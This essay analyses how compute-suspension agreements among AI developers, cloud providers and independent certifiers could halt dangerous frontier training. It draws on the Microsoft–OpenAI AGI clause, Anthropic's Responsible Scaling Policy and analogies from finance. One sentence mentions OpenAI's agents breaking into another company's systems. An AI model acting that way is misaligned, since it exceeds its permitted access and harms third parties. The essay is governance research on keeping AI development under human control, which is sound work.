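Microsoft and OpenAI went further towards naming an independent certifier. Their partnership long included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. The companies reportedly adopted a more specific test, which required OpenAI's systems to be able to generate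 about $100 billion in profits (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). They could still dispute a forecast of what a system was able to earn.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI could no longer make the decision alone (TechRadar, *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*). Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

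The panel appears to have lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and process had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, which is a reasonable inference, but the published summary doesn't confirm it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later, it welcomed the public to "the AGI era". If the panel had still been in place, Microsoft and OpenAI might have had to decide whether that slogan was a formal declaration.

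The panel would be a poor model for a suspension in one respect, because the experts could examine whether OpenAI had reached AGI only after OpenAI declared it. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it, but a developer close to a suspension has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Whoever certifies a suspension therefore needs access to the evidence and the right to open an inquiry without waiting for the developer.

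Embedded evaluators are obvious candidates for the role of certifier. Amodei's September plan has them check whether a company follows its stated safety practices and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. But TheZvi argues that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who only report what they see also have less power than a certifier, whose declaration would oblige a provider to act. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that under Amodei's proposed law, government testers or licensed third parties could block both releases and internal training.

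### How often an alarm is right

Even an honest certifier with full access will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a dangerous capability is present in 2% of a developer's testing periods, and that the test detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe periods.

Out of 1,000 periods, 20 are dangerous and the test detects 18 of them. The other 980 are safe, but the test gives an alarm in 49. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

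18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the test looks accurate, because safe periods greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose the certifier adds a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. The result depends on whether both tests must give an alarm or one is enough.

| Rule for suspending | Dangers caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 safe periods | Alarms that are right |
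| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both of two tests | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Either of two tests | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% |

Requiring both tests removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also nearly doubles the number of missed suspensions (cases where the danger is real but nobody cuts off the compute), from 2 to 3.8. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do (see "Automatic and discretionary execution").

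Two tests are rarely fully independent, especially if the same staff run them or both use similar tasks. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms but still caught 90% of the dangers the first one found, an alarm from both would be right only about 40% of the time. A second team using its own methods would help more than a second run of the same test.

Testing fewer models can also make alarms more reliable. If a compute threshold excluded enough safe models to raise the share of dangerous periods from 2% to 20%, a single alarm would be right about 82% of the time. This is a good argument for Amodei's June design, which uses compute to choose which models to test and the test results to determine what happens to them.

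The contract also has to say whether an alarm is enough to trigger a suspension or the danger must be real. A provider that acts on a false alarm has done what it promised under the first condition, but under the second the suspension is wrongful and the developer may have a claim against the provider. Providers would therefore be unlikely to agree to act quickly under the second condition. One compromise is to let the first alarm justify a hold of a few days and require a second, independent alarm for a longer suspension.

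### How a suspension ends

An expiry date is the simplest way to end a suspension. The developer knows how long it will be without compute, and nobody has to prove anything. But the developer could wait out the suspension and restart work even if the danger remains, as it could under Amodei's 60- to 90-day period if the agency didn't extend it.

Requiring proof of a remedy avoids this, provided the parties can describe the remedy in advance. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He calls for a "concrete milestone", but researchers might argue for years about whether a new method was a real successor. Anthropic has similarly paused the general release of new frontier models until there are improvements to its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. Anyone enforcing that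 condition would need to know how much improvement was enough.

A certifier could instead decide when the danger has passed. This allows for remedies that nobody foresaw, but it gives the certifier a great deal of power and exposes it to pressure from a developer that is losing money every day. A government that orders the cut-off may also decide when to lift it, as in the restoration of Anthropic's models (see "When a government compels or forbids a cut-off").

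The parties can combine these methods. For example, the suspension might expire after 30 days unless the certifier publishes reasons for renewing it. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to extend the suspension. If the suspension continues until the developer proves that it has fixed the problem, the burden is on the developer. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the suspension would then end under the first rule but continue under the second.

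OpenAI's August rule for its own alerts required staff to pause the activity unless they could quickly show that the alert was false, which put the burden on those who wanted to continue. Amodei instead treats continuing as the default for Anthropic as a whole. He believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". TheZvi replied that he saw no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice in time.

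There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer after an alarm, because the developer has the model, the data and the staff. In the false-alarm example, one alarm raises the chance of danger from 2% to 27%. If an independent second test then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3.7%, still nearly twice the original level. Another clean result lowers it to about 0.4%. On these assumptions, a developer would need two clean results to bring the risk back to 2% or lower.

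### Renegotiation near the trigger

Once a suspension is likely, the developer and the provider might both prefer to raise the threshold for triggering it. The developer would lose time to its competitors, and the provider might lose revenue or an important customer. The people the suspension was meant to protect are not parties to the contract and may never learn of the change.

The Microsoft–OpenAI clause appears to have disappeared in this way, although there is no sign that the companies dropped it to avoid an imminent declaration. They had enough reason to simplify their partnership, and no one else had to consent. Commitments a company makes only to itself are even easier to change. Anthropic removed the pause clause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and Amodei calls its latest voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh.

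The parties could also weaken the agreement in less visible ways, without changing the threshold. They might appoint a friendlier certifier, choose an easier test or redefine the end of training. The provider might waive its duty to act. A rule against weakening the agreement would have to cover all of these.

One safeguard would be to delay any amendment that weakens the agreement. With a 180-day delay, a developer could not use an amendment to protect a 90-day training run from suspension once the run had begun. The agreement could also require that the certifier consent to the change and that the change be published, and it could forbid any weakening once the certifier had opened an inquiry. Amendments that made the agreement stricter could take effect at once. Amodei's waiting period is similarly asymmetric, since the passage that sets it out gives the agency discretion to lengthen the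 period but mentions none to shorten it.

The parties may need to correct a limit well before 180 days have passed, for example if a limit on perplexity turns out to depend on how each company divides text into tokens. The certifier could approve an early correction, but only after recalculating the developer's latest results under both the old and corrected limits. If those results would trigger a suspension under the old limit but not the corrected one, the correction should wait until the certifier has ruled on the current model.

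## Automatic and discretionary execution

Once the certifier has declared the trigger met, somebody or something still has to cut off the compute. An agreement can give the intermediary more or less say in this, and four arrangements cover most of the range:

1. A power to act. The intermediary may cut off the developer but doesn't have to. Musk's claim that SpaceX could reclaim its compute from Anthropic describes a power of this kind.
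2. A duty to act. The intermediary must carry out the suspension when it receives a valid notice from the certifier, and breaches the contract if it doesn't.
3. A default-off licence. The developer's permission to compute expires unless someone renews it, so inaction stops the work ("Custody of keys, licences and model weights" explains how).
4. A technical cut-off. Software or hardware ends the job when it receives the agreed signal, and nobody at the intermediary has to do anything.

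An intermediary with a power to act can decide whether to carry out the suspension, while the licence and the technical cut-off make it automatic. A duty to act falls in between, because the intermediary has given up the right to reconsider but its staff can still delay or refuse.

| Arrangement | If the intermediary does nothing | What people still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to act | The work continues | Whether to cut off the developer, when, and how much of its work to stop |
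| Duty to act | The work continues, in breach of contract | Whether the notice is genuine, which jobs it covers, and whether to obey |
| Default-off licence | The work stops when the licence expires | Whether to renew, and how long each licence lasts |
| Technical cut-off | The work stops | Which signals the system accepts, which jobs it ends, and who can override it |

In all four cases, people also make the earlier decisions, with the parties choosing the trigger and appointing the certifier, who judges the evidence. Connecting a test score directly to the switch would remove the certifier's ruling, but people would still have to choose the test, set the pass mark and decide how hard to push the model during testing. Automatic execution therefore moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where outsiders may find it harder to see.

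A technical cut-off can also fail without anyone deciding to block it. OpenAI expected its training run of 20 September to stop by itself, but a person had to stop it hours later.

### Promises that are hard to break

The main argument for limiting discretion comes from bargaining theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their options. When keeping a promise will hurt the person who made it, others have little reason to believe it unless breaking it would be worse or impossible. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders couldn't enforce its promise to repay.

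Schelling also explained why involving another party can make a threat more credible. A driver who threatens to sue after an accident may well give up, but an insurance company is more likely to go ahead because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. A compute provider could have a similar reason to carry out a suspension if it had signed suspension agreements with many developers and would lose their trust by making an exception for one. This reason would not apply to a provider with a single enormous customer.

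Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a related argument about governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People expect the government to protect the houses once enough are standing, so they build, and the government then pays for the defences. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

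Like the house builders, a developer that expects its provider to relent has little reason to prepare safeguards before the trigger. When the trigger comes, the missing safeguards make the suspension longer and more expensive, which gives the provider a stronger reason to relent. A credible threat of suspension could therefore encourage the developer to prepare safeguards, even if the suspension never happens.

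Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect only after two years. The delay on amendments that weaken the agreement, described in "The conditions that start and end a suspension", serves the same purpose.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic presented it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic removed the policy's pause clause in February 2026.

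Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0 of the policy: the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, political support for regulation had weakened, and some higher-level safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

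Anthropic's old pledge to pause was weaker than many people believed because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they argue that the pledge at least made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation.

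Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, denies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy was meant to bind Anthropic, and writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards and to develop practices that regulators could adopt. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding, and argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

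Whatever Anthropic intended, the timing fits Kydland and Prescott's argument. In 2023 the higher thresholds were distant, and it was easy to promise to stop. Karnofsky writes that by February 2026 the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to make that choice. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. In April Anthropic gave the trust the right to request external reviews of its risk reports, but this right does not let it insist on a pause.

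Anthropic's old pledge would have been harder to abandon as a contract with compute providers, since Anthropic would have needed their consent. But a provider that enforced the pledge could have held Anthropic back for years while other developers continued, which is the outcome Anthropic most wanted to avoid. This is a good reason to make a long suspension depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's new policy has a similar provision in an appendix, which the July version still lists. The company will delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such a case and it can't yet do the same. But it expects to often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, and will then use its own judgement. In a contract, the certifier would have to make that assessment, which requires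 access to several rival companies.

### When a rigid rule misfires

Karnofsky's main objection to binding commitments is that the people who write them may not foresee the future well enough. If they do, a commitment makes the wrong action harder later, but if they don't, it gets in the way of the right one. This objection applies even if competitors aren't a problem. People may also follow the letter of a rule they find unreasonable while ignoring its purpose.

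His best example comes from Anthropic's tests. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. Stronger safeguards were a tolerable response to that uncertainty, but a suspension until the question was settled would have stopped the work for most of a year. By then Anthropic would probably have wanted to train a different model.

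Rigid rules can also distort the evidence. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a higher threshold reached under the old policy, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An automatic suspension would increase the pressure on whoever certifies the trigger, because no one could later correct a mistake. The certifier might respond by demanding more and more evidence.

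Economists have looked for ways to keep some flexibility without losing credibility. Susanne Lohmann showed in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) that a government can do better by appointing an independent central banker whom it can overrule only at a cost. The government then intervenes only when the shock is extreme. A suspension agreement could likewise allow an override that requires published reasons and a payment. The payment would have to be large compared with the value of a frontier model, or the developer would treat it as a fee for carrying on.

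The case for flexibility is much stronger for long suspensions than for short ones. If a rule wrongly stops a training run for two days, the developer can resume from a checkpoint, but after a mistaken suspension of a year, the company may never catch up.

### What the two kinds of error cost

The illustrative alarm figures from "The conditions that start and end a suspension" show when automatic execution is worth its extra mistakes. In 1,000 testing periods, the test caught 18 of 20 dangers and gave 49 false alarms.

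Suppose automatic execution suspends work after every alarm. Under discretionary execution, a human reviewer at the provider examines each alarm and acts on 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The reviewer suspends work in 10.8 of the dangerous periods (60% of 18) and 4.9 of the safe ones (10% of 49).

| Execution | Missed suspensions | Wrongful suspensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | 2 | 49 |
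| After human review | 9.2 | 4.9 |

The fractions are averages over many sets of 1,000 periods. "Wrongful" here means that no danger was present .

Let M be the average cost of a missed suspension, over and above the cost of stopping the work, and W the average cost of a wrongful one. Automatic execution is cheaper if

2M + 49W < 9.2M + 4.9W,

which simplifies to 44.1W < 7.2M, or M/W > 6.125.

Automatic execution therefore has a lower expected harm than human review when a missed suspension is more than about 6.1 times as harmful as a wrongful one. Human review is better when the ratio is between about 0.45 and 6.1. Below about 0.45, ignoring every alarm would have the lowest expected harm.

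Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for its first data centre. At that rate, a wrongful two-week suspension would waste roughly $580 million in rent. If that were the whole cost, automatic execution would pay off once a missed suspension cost more than about $3.6 billion on average. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at more than $10 billion. To reach the break-even point, a missed suspension would need about a 36% chance of leading to a $10 billion attack, or about a 0.36% chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe. But rent is only part of the cost of a wrongful suspension, since the developer may also lose customers and its lead over competitors.

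The break-even ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. In general it is

[(1 − p) × f × (1 − b)] / [p × d × (1 − a)],

where p is the share of periods that are dangerous, d the share of dangers that the test detects, and f its false-alarm rate in safe periods. The reviewer acts on a share a of true alarms and a share b of false ones.

- If a compute threshold raises the share of dangerous periods from 2% to 20%, the ratio falls from 6.1 to 0.5.
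- If two independent tests must both give an alarm, it falls to about 0.34.
- If the reviewer acts on 90% of true alarms instead of 60%, it rises to 24.5.

An agreement can make automatic execution more attractive by improving the trigger, or human review more attractive by choosing a better reviewer. A cloud provider that depends on the developer for billions in revenue is unlikely to be a good reviewer, which is a reason to give the task to someone the developer doesn't pay.

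The calculation ignores delay, so it counts a reviewer's correct decision as a success even if it takes a week and may come too late. The calculation also assumes that the certifier behaves the same way under automatic execution as under human review. If a nervous certifier blocked 40% of true alarms and 90% of false ones before they reached an automatic switch, the results would be identical to those of human review.

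### Banks, stock markets and sanctions

American bank regulators once had wide discretion over failing banks, and they often delayed acting. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, they left many insolvent lenders open, and those lenders' losses kept growing. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut calculated in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000) that the crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

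Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which took effect in December 1992. It sorts banks by their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, and requires regulators to take stronger measures as the cushion shrinks. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, the regulator must generally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it can justify another course.

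The results are mixed. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks increased their capital ratios after the reform without taking on more risk to compensate, which suggests they took the threat seriously. But the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process and failed since 2008 had caused losses to the deposit insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had not gone through it. The Office noted that capital tends to deteriorate after other signs of trouble. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within days while still officially "well capitalized", so the process never began.

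A suspension could fail in the same way if its trigger measured something that changed only after the danger had arrived. Banks are otherwise an easier case. The regulator has the legal power to close them, and they report their capital every quarter under common accounting rules, whereas no comparable accounting exists for dangerous capabilities.

Stock exchanges go further and use technical cut-offs. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when investors had only about 14 minutes of trading. That evening the regulator suspended the mechanism. It said the circuit breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt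 and so bring it closer.

The American version worked better in March 2020, when the pandemic hit share prices. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% threshold stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. Prices kept falling after some of the halts, but the halts were meant to give investors time to think.

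The two countries differed in more than the spacing of their thresholds, so the comparison can't prove that China's narrow gap of two percentage points caused the failure. But it suggests that a developer that sees a suspension approaching might speed up its run, make extra copies of its checkpoints or move work to another provider. The developer has the most time to do this when it can watch the trigger approaching, which is an argument for blocking it from exporting checkpoints some way below the threshold.

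The American trading halts also show the value of keeping an automatic measure brief. If the cost of a wrongful suspension is proportional to its length, a two-day suspension costs a seventh as much as a two-week one, and the break-even figure falls from $3.6 billion to about $510 million. Someone would still have to decide within those two days whether to extend the suspension, perhaps with little new evidence. This is easier for an exchange, because everyone can see the index and a halt ends after 15 minutes whatever has happened to prices.

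United Nations sanctions on Iran offer the closest parallel to a default-off licence. The Security Council lifted them under Resolution 2231 in 2015, as part of a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not use its veto to block their return.

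France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the fifteen votes, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also won four. The sanctions formally returned on 28 September at midnight GMT. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as legally invalid, arguing among other things that the three European countries had not followed the deal's dispute procedure. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days, but Russia refused to recognise the measures.

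The mechanism prevented a veto, as its designers intended, but it couldn't make governments enforce the result. The Europeans could also largely choose when to give notice. The United States had tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020 and failed. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had left the deal two years before and so, they argued, was no longer entitled to give notice. A suspension agreement should therefore name who may send a notice and say whether a party that has left the agreement keeps that right.

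The comparison with sanctions is weaker on enforcement. Governments still have to enforce sanctions after they return, whereas an expired compute licence could itself stop the machines if the hardware actually requires a valid licence to run.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

An automated cut-off went wrong on 19 May 2026, when Google suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's software. Railway ran partly on Google Cloud, partly on Amazon's cloud and partly on its own machines.

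Railway engineers Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, but the outage lasted until 06:14 the next morning. Their times for the start are slightly inconsistent. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 and its staff identified the suspension as the cause at 22:19, but the report dates the suspension to 22:20. With either start time, losing access for less than 20 minutes caused an outage of about eight hours.

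Restoring access to the account didn't restart anything. Storage disks, computers and network connections each had to be recovered separately. Railway's systems outside Google Cloud were still running, but they relied on software in Google Cloud to direct traffic to them. When their stored copies of those directions expired, users could no longer reach them either.

Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google suspended Railway's account "incorrectly, as part of an automated action" that affected many customers. This is good evidence that software was involved, although it comes from the customer. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ covered the incident in *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Railway was still awaiting the results of Google's internal review when it published its report. It remains unclear whether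 a Google employee chose the criteria that caught Railway or approved the list of accounts before the suspensions took effect.

The two sides also seem to disagree about whether Google gave warning. Railway's engineers say that Google did not contact customers beforehand. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports, without naming its source, that Google had found a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users that they might lose access. Both accounts could be true if Google's warnings reached other customers but not Railway.

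Google had faced this problem before, in 2018, when it cut off a customer that monitored wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries and the customer complained publicly. Google then stopped automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who paid offline, delayed them for established online customers, and promised other users a second human review, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* (2018). Those promises concerned fraud, so they may not have covered the action against Railway, but they show a provider adding human judgement after an automated error.

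Railway got its account back unusually quickly. It reportedly spends at least $10 million a year with Google and had an account manager to call. Less than two weeks earlier, a Google community manager acknowledged in *Navigating Google Cloud project suspensions and the appeals process* (ErikaB, 2026) that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks for a decision on an appeal.

A pre-agreed suspension would avoid some of these problems. Railway had not agreed to any trigger and had no certifier to consult, and Google's system was screening a huge number of accounts for abuse rather than responding to a notice about one. Training also tolerates interruptions better than web hosting does, but a developer serving a model to the public would be as exposed as Railway was, particularly if the provider that suspended service also hosted the software that routes users' requests.

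Much of the damage came from how broad the cut-off was. Google's action affected disks and networks as well as computers, and Railway's customers could not reach their own backups. An agreement could limit a technical cut-off to the accelerators and leave storage and networking in place, with controls to stop the developer from moving its checkpoints elsewhere. It should also include a tested restart procedure, because the longer recovery takes, the more harm a false alarm does.

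After the outage, Railway decided to keep Google only as a backup. One of Railway's customers told InfoQ's readers that it had moved to Microsoft's cloud in an emergency. A provider whose automatic system made similar mistakes with AI developers could lose the customers it had agreed to restrain.

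## The contracts and laws that let a provider cut off a customer

Cloud companies already reserve the right to cut off their customers. The customer agreement for Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), lets the company suspend a customer's access to all or part of its services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". AWS can also suspend a customer for suspected fraud, a serious breach of contract or unpaid bills.

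Google (2025) gives a customer that breaks its acceptable use policy 24 hours to correct the violation, after which Google "may Suspend all or part" of the customer's use. It can suspend immediately to protect its infrastructure or other customers, or to comply with the law. Google's log of revisions up to June lists no later changes to the suspension section (Google, 2026). A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows no change to that section in the September version either, although that version gives Google more power to suspend customers who might not pay.

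Microsoft's *For Online Services* lists forbidden uses, such as trying to gain unauthorised access to another system. Microsoft may suspend a customer for these uses, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary", and it will give reasonable notice unless it believes the matter is urgent.

All three companies have the right to suspend a customer, but they don't have to use it. The commitments Google and Microsoft do make limit suspensions. Google will lift an immediate suspension once its cause is resolved, and Microsoft will keep a suspension narrow.

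These rights also apply more clearly to an incident than to a test result. Agents that break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, clearly pose a security risk to a third party. A model that shows the same ability in a closed test hasn't attacked anyone, so a provider would have to read the contract broadly to cut off the model's developer.

The standard terms could turn a temporary suspension into a permanent one. AWS may terminate the agreement if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, and it then doesn't have to keep the customer's data for the usual 30 days after termination. An older Microsoft subscription agreement, still on the company's website, lets Microsoft end a subscription and delete the data if the customer hasn't dealt with the cause of the suspension within 60 days. A developer that stopped for three months could lose its checkpoints under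 either set of terms, so a suspension agreement has to override those terms.

### What large customers negotiate

Frontier developers probably don't rent compute on these terms. Google's terms don't apply to customers who have signed an offline contract, and Solicitors Journal (2026) notes that AI vendors will negotiate when a deal is large or strategic enough. The article suggests customers ask for proper notice, quick restoration of service, and lower fees if they lose access to the best models.

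Company filings show only part of what large customers have negotiated. SpaceX's summary of its contracts with Anthropic, reproduced in Willison (2026), covers the price, term and 90-day notice period but mentions no right to suspend. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google's contract with SpaceX can also end on 90 days' notice.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, has publicly filed its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI and its equivalent contract with Meta. It left out passages that it considers private and immaterial, and these could include a special suspension term.

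### A three-party agreement

The developer and the provider could sign an agreement with the certifier that turns the provider's right to suspend into a duty. American lenders already use a similar contract, called a deposit account control agreement, when a business borrows against its bank account. The business, the lender and the bank sign it. The business can usually use the account freely until the lender sends a notice, after which the bank follows the lender's instructions without asking the business again.

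In a suspension agreement, the developer replaces the business, the compute provider replaces the bank, and the certifier replaces the lender. The times in the clauses below are illustrative.

The agreement starts with a standing instruction that authorises the provider to stop the developer's covered work when the provider receives a valid notice. The provider promises both the developer and the certifier that it will do so. The promise to the certifier is essential because a customer can normally withdraw an instruction it has given to its own supplier.

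The form of the notice determines what the provider has to check. The notice might name the agreement, the clusters and the expiry date, and carry digital signatures from two of the certifier's officers. The provider would verify the signatures, then call the certifier on a number agreed beforehand in case someone has stolen the signing keys. The provider would not receive the test results, because it has no reason to judge them.

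The provider's deadlines might be 15 minutes to acknowledge the notice, one hour to block new jobs and four hours to end those already running, which leaves time to save a final checkpoint. A provider that finds a fault in the notice would have to report it within the first hour so that the certifier can send a corrected one.

The scope clause lists the clusters and types of workload that must stop. It also protects what must continue, such as storage and safety monitoring. The provider may not delete data or terminate the lease because of the suspension, and the developer in turn agrees not to move its checkpoints elsewhere while the suspension lasts.

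The main reason to make the certifier a party to the contract is to limit the withdrawal of consent. If only the developer and provider are parties, they can generally cancel the contract whenever they both want to, even if its terms forbid it. If the certifier is also a party, they need its signature too. The clause that limits withdrawal should also include the developer's promise to use only providers that have signed.

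The liability clause has to make obeying a notice safer for the provider than ignoring it. AWS's standard terms already exclude claims for lost profits or unavailable services, and cap most other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. For a customer paying $1.25 billion a month, that cap would be about $15 billion, so a provider could still risk a large sum by relying on the certifier's judgement. The suspension agreement should therefore protect a provider that obeys an apparently valid notice in good faith, even if the certifier was wrong. The provider would remain liable for ignoring a notice or for cutting off more than the notice covered.

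That protection can't bind outsiders, such as businesses that rely on the developer's model. The developer could promise to cover any claims they bring against the provider, but a statute would give the provider stronger protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for example, shields online services that remove material in good faith after a copyright complaint, and makes complainants liable for knowingly misrepresenting the facts. A law on compute suspensions could similarly shield providers that act in good faith and make certifiers liable for knowing misrepresentations.

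Finally, the parties need a way to settle disputes after the machines have stopped. British construction law is a useful model. Under a 1996 Act, either side of a construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide, and both must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator gives a final ruling. A suspension needs a faster version. An arbitrator might rule within two days on whether the notice was genuine and covered the right machines, and an expert panel might take ten days to review whether the trigger had been met. The compute would stay off in the meantime, and any claim for money could wait.

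The developer might still ask a court to order the provider to restore access. The developer's earlier consent would weaken its case, but no contract can guarantee that a judge will refuse.

### Acting on documents alone

Banks have long acted on notices without judging the dispute behind them. In a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a beneficiary, such as a supplier, if the bank's customer fails to meet an obligation. The beneficiary must present the documents that the letter specifies, often just a signed statement that the customer has defaulted. If the bank finds that the documents match the letter, it pays and then recovers the money from its customer.

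The bank has to pay even if its customer denies that there was a default. In the United States, Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, gives the bank a reasonable time to examine the documents, up to seven business days. A bank that rejects them has to identify the faults promptly and generally can't rely on other faults later.

Fraud is the main exception. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a buyer of bristles alleged that the seller had filled the crates with cow hair and rubbish. The documents were in order, but a New York court allowed the buyer to try to block the payment. Under the modern rule, a court can stop payment if a document is forged or materially fraudulent, or if paying would help the beneficiary commit a material fraud. The person objecting must be more likely than not to prove this. Until a court intervenes,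 a bank acting in good faith may generally pay despite an allegation of fraud.

A suspension agreement could adopt the same rule. The provider would have to act even if the certifier had honestly misread a test, and the developer would have to appeal afterwards. A court could intervene if the certifier had invented the result to help a competitor. If the exception were broader, a developer could delay every suspension by disputing the evidence.

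The comparison is weaker for the harm a mistake causes. If a bank pays wrongly, a court can order someone to return the fixed sum it paid, but nobody can give a developer back the weeks it lost to a wrongful suspension. Seven business days would also be far too long to examine a notice, but software can verify a digital signature in seconds.

### Who pays for idle machines

Standard cloud terms put most of the cost of a suspension on the customer. AWS customers are responsible for any charges AWS bills them for the suspension period. Under an Oracle clause that Law Insider found in 62 contracts, the customer's data stays available during a suspension, but the customer must still pay.

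Large contracts often go further, with take-or-pay terms that require the customer to pay for idle capacity too. Microsoft sells blocks of Azure capacity that customers can't cancel, and it gives no refund or credit for the unused portion. When the block's term ends, Microsoft removes the customer from the machines. If a two-week suspension fell within a six-week block, the developer would lose a third of its time unless Microsoft agreed to add the lost days at the end.

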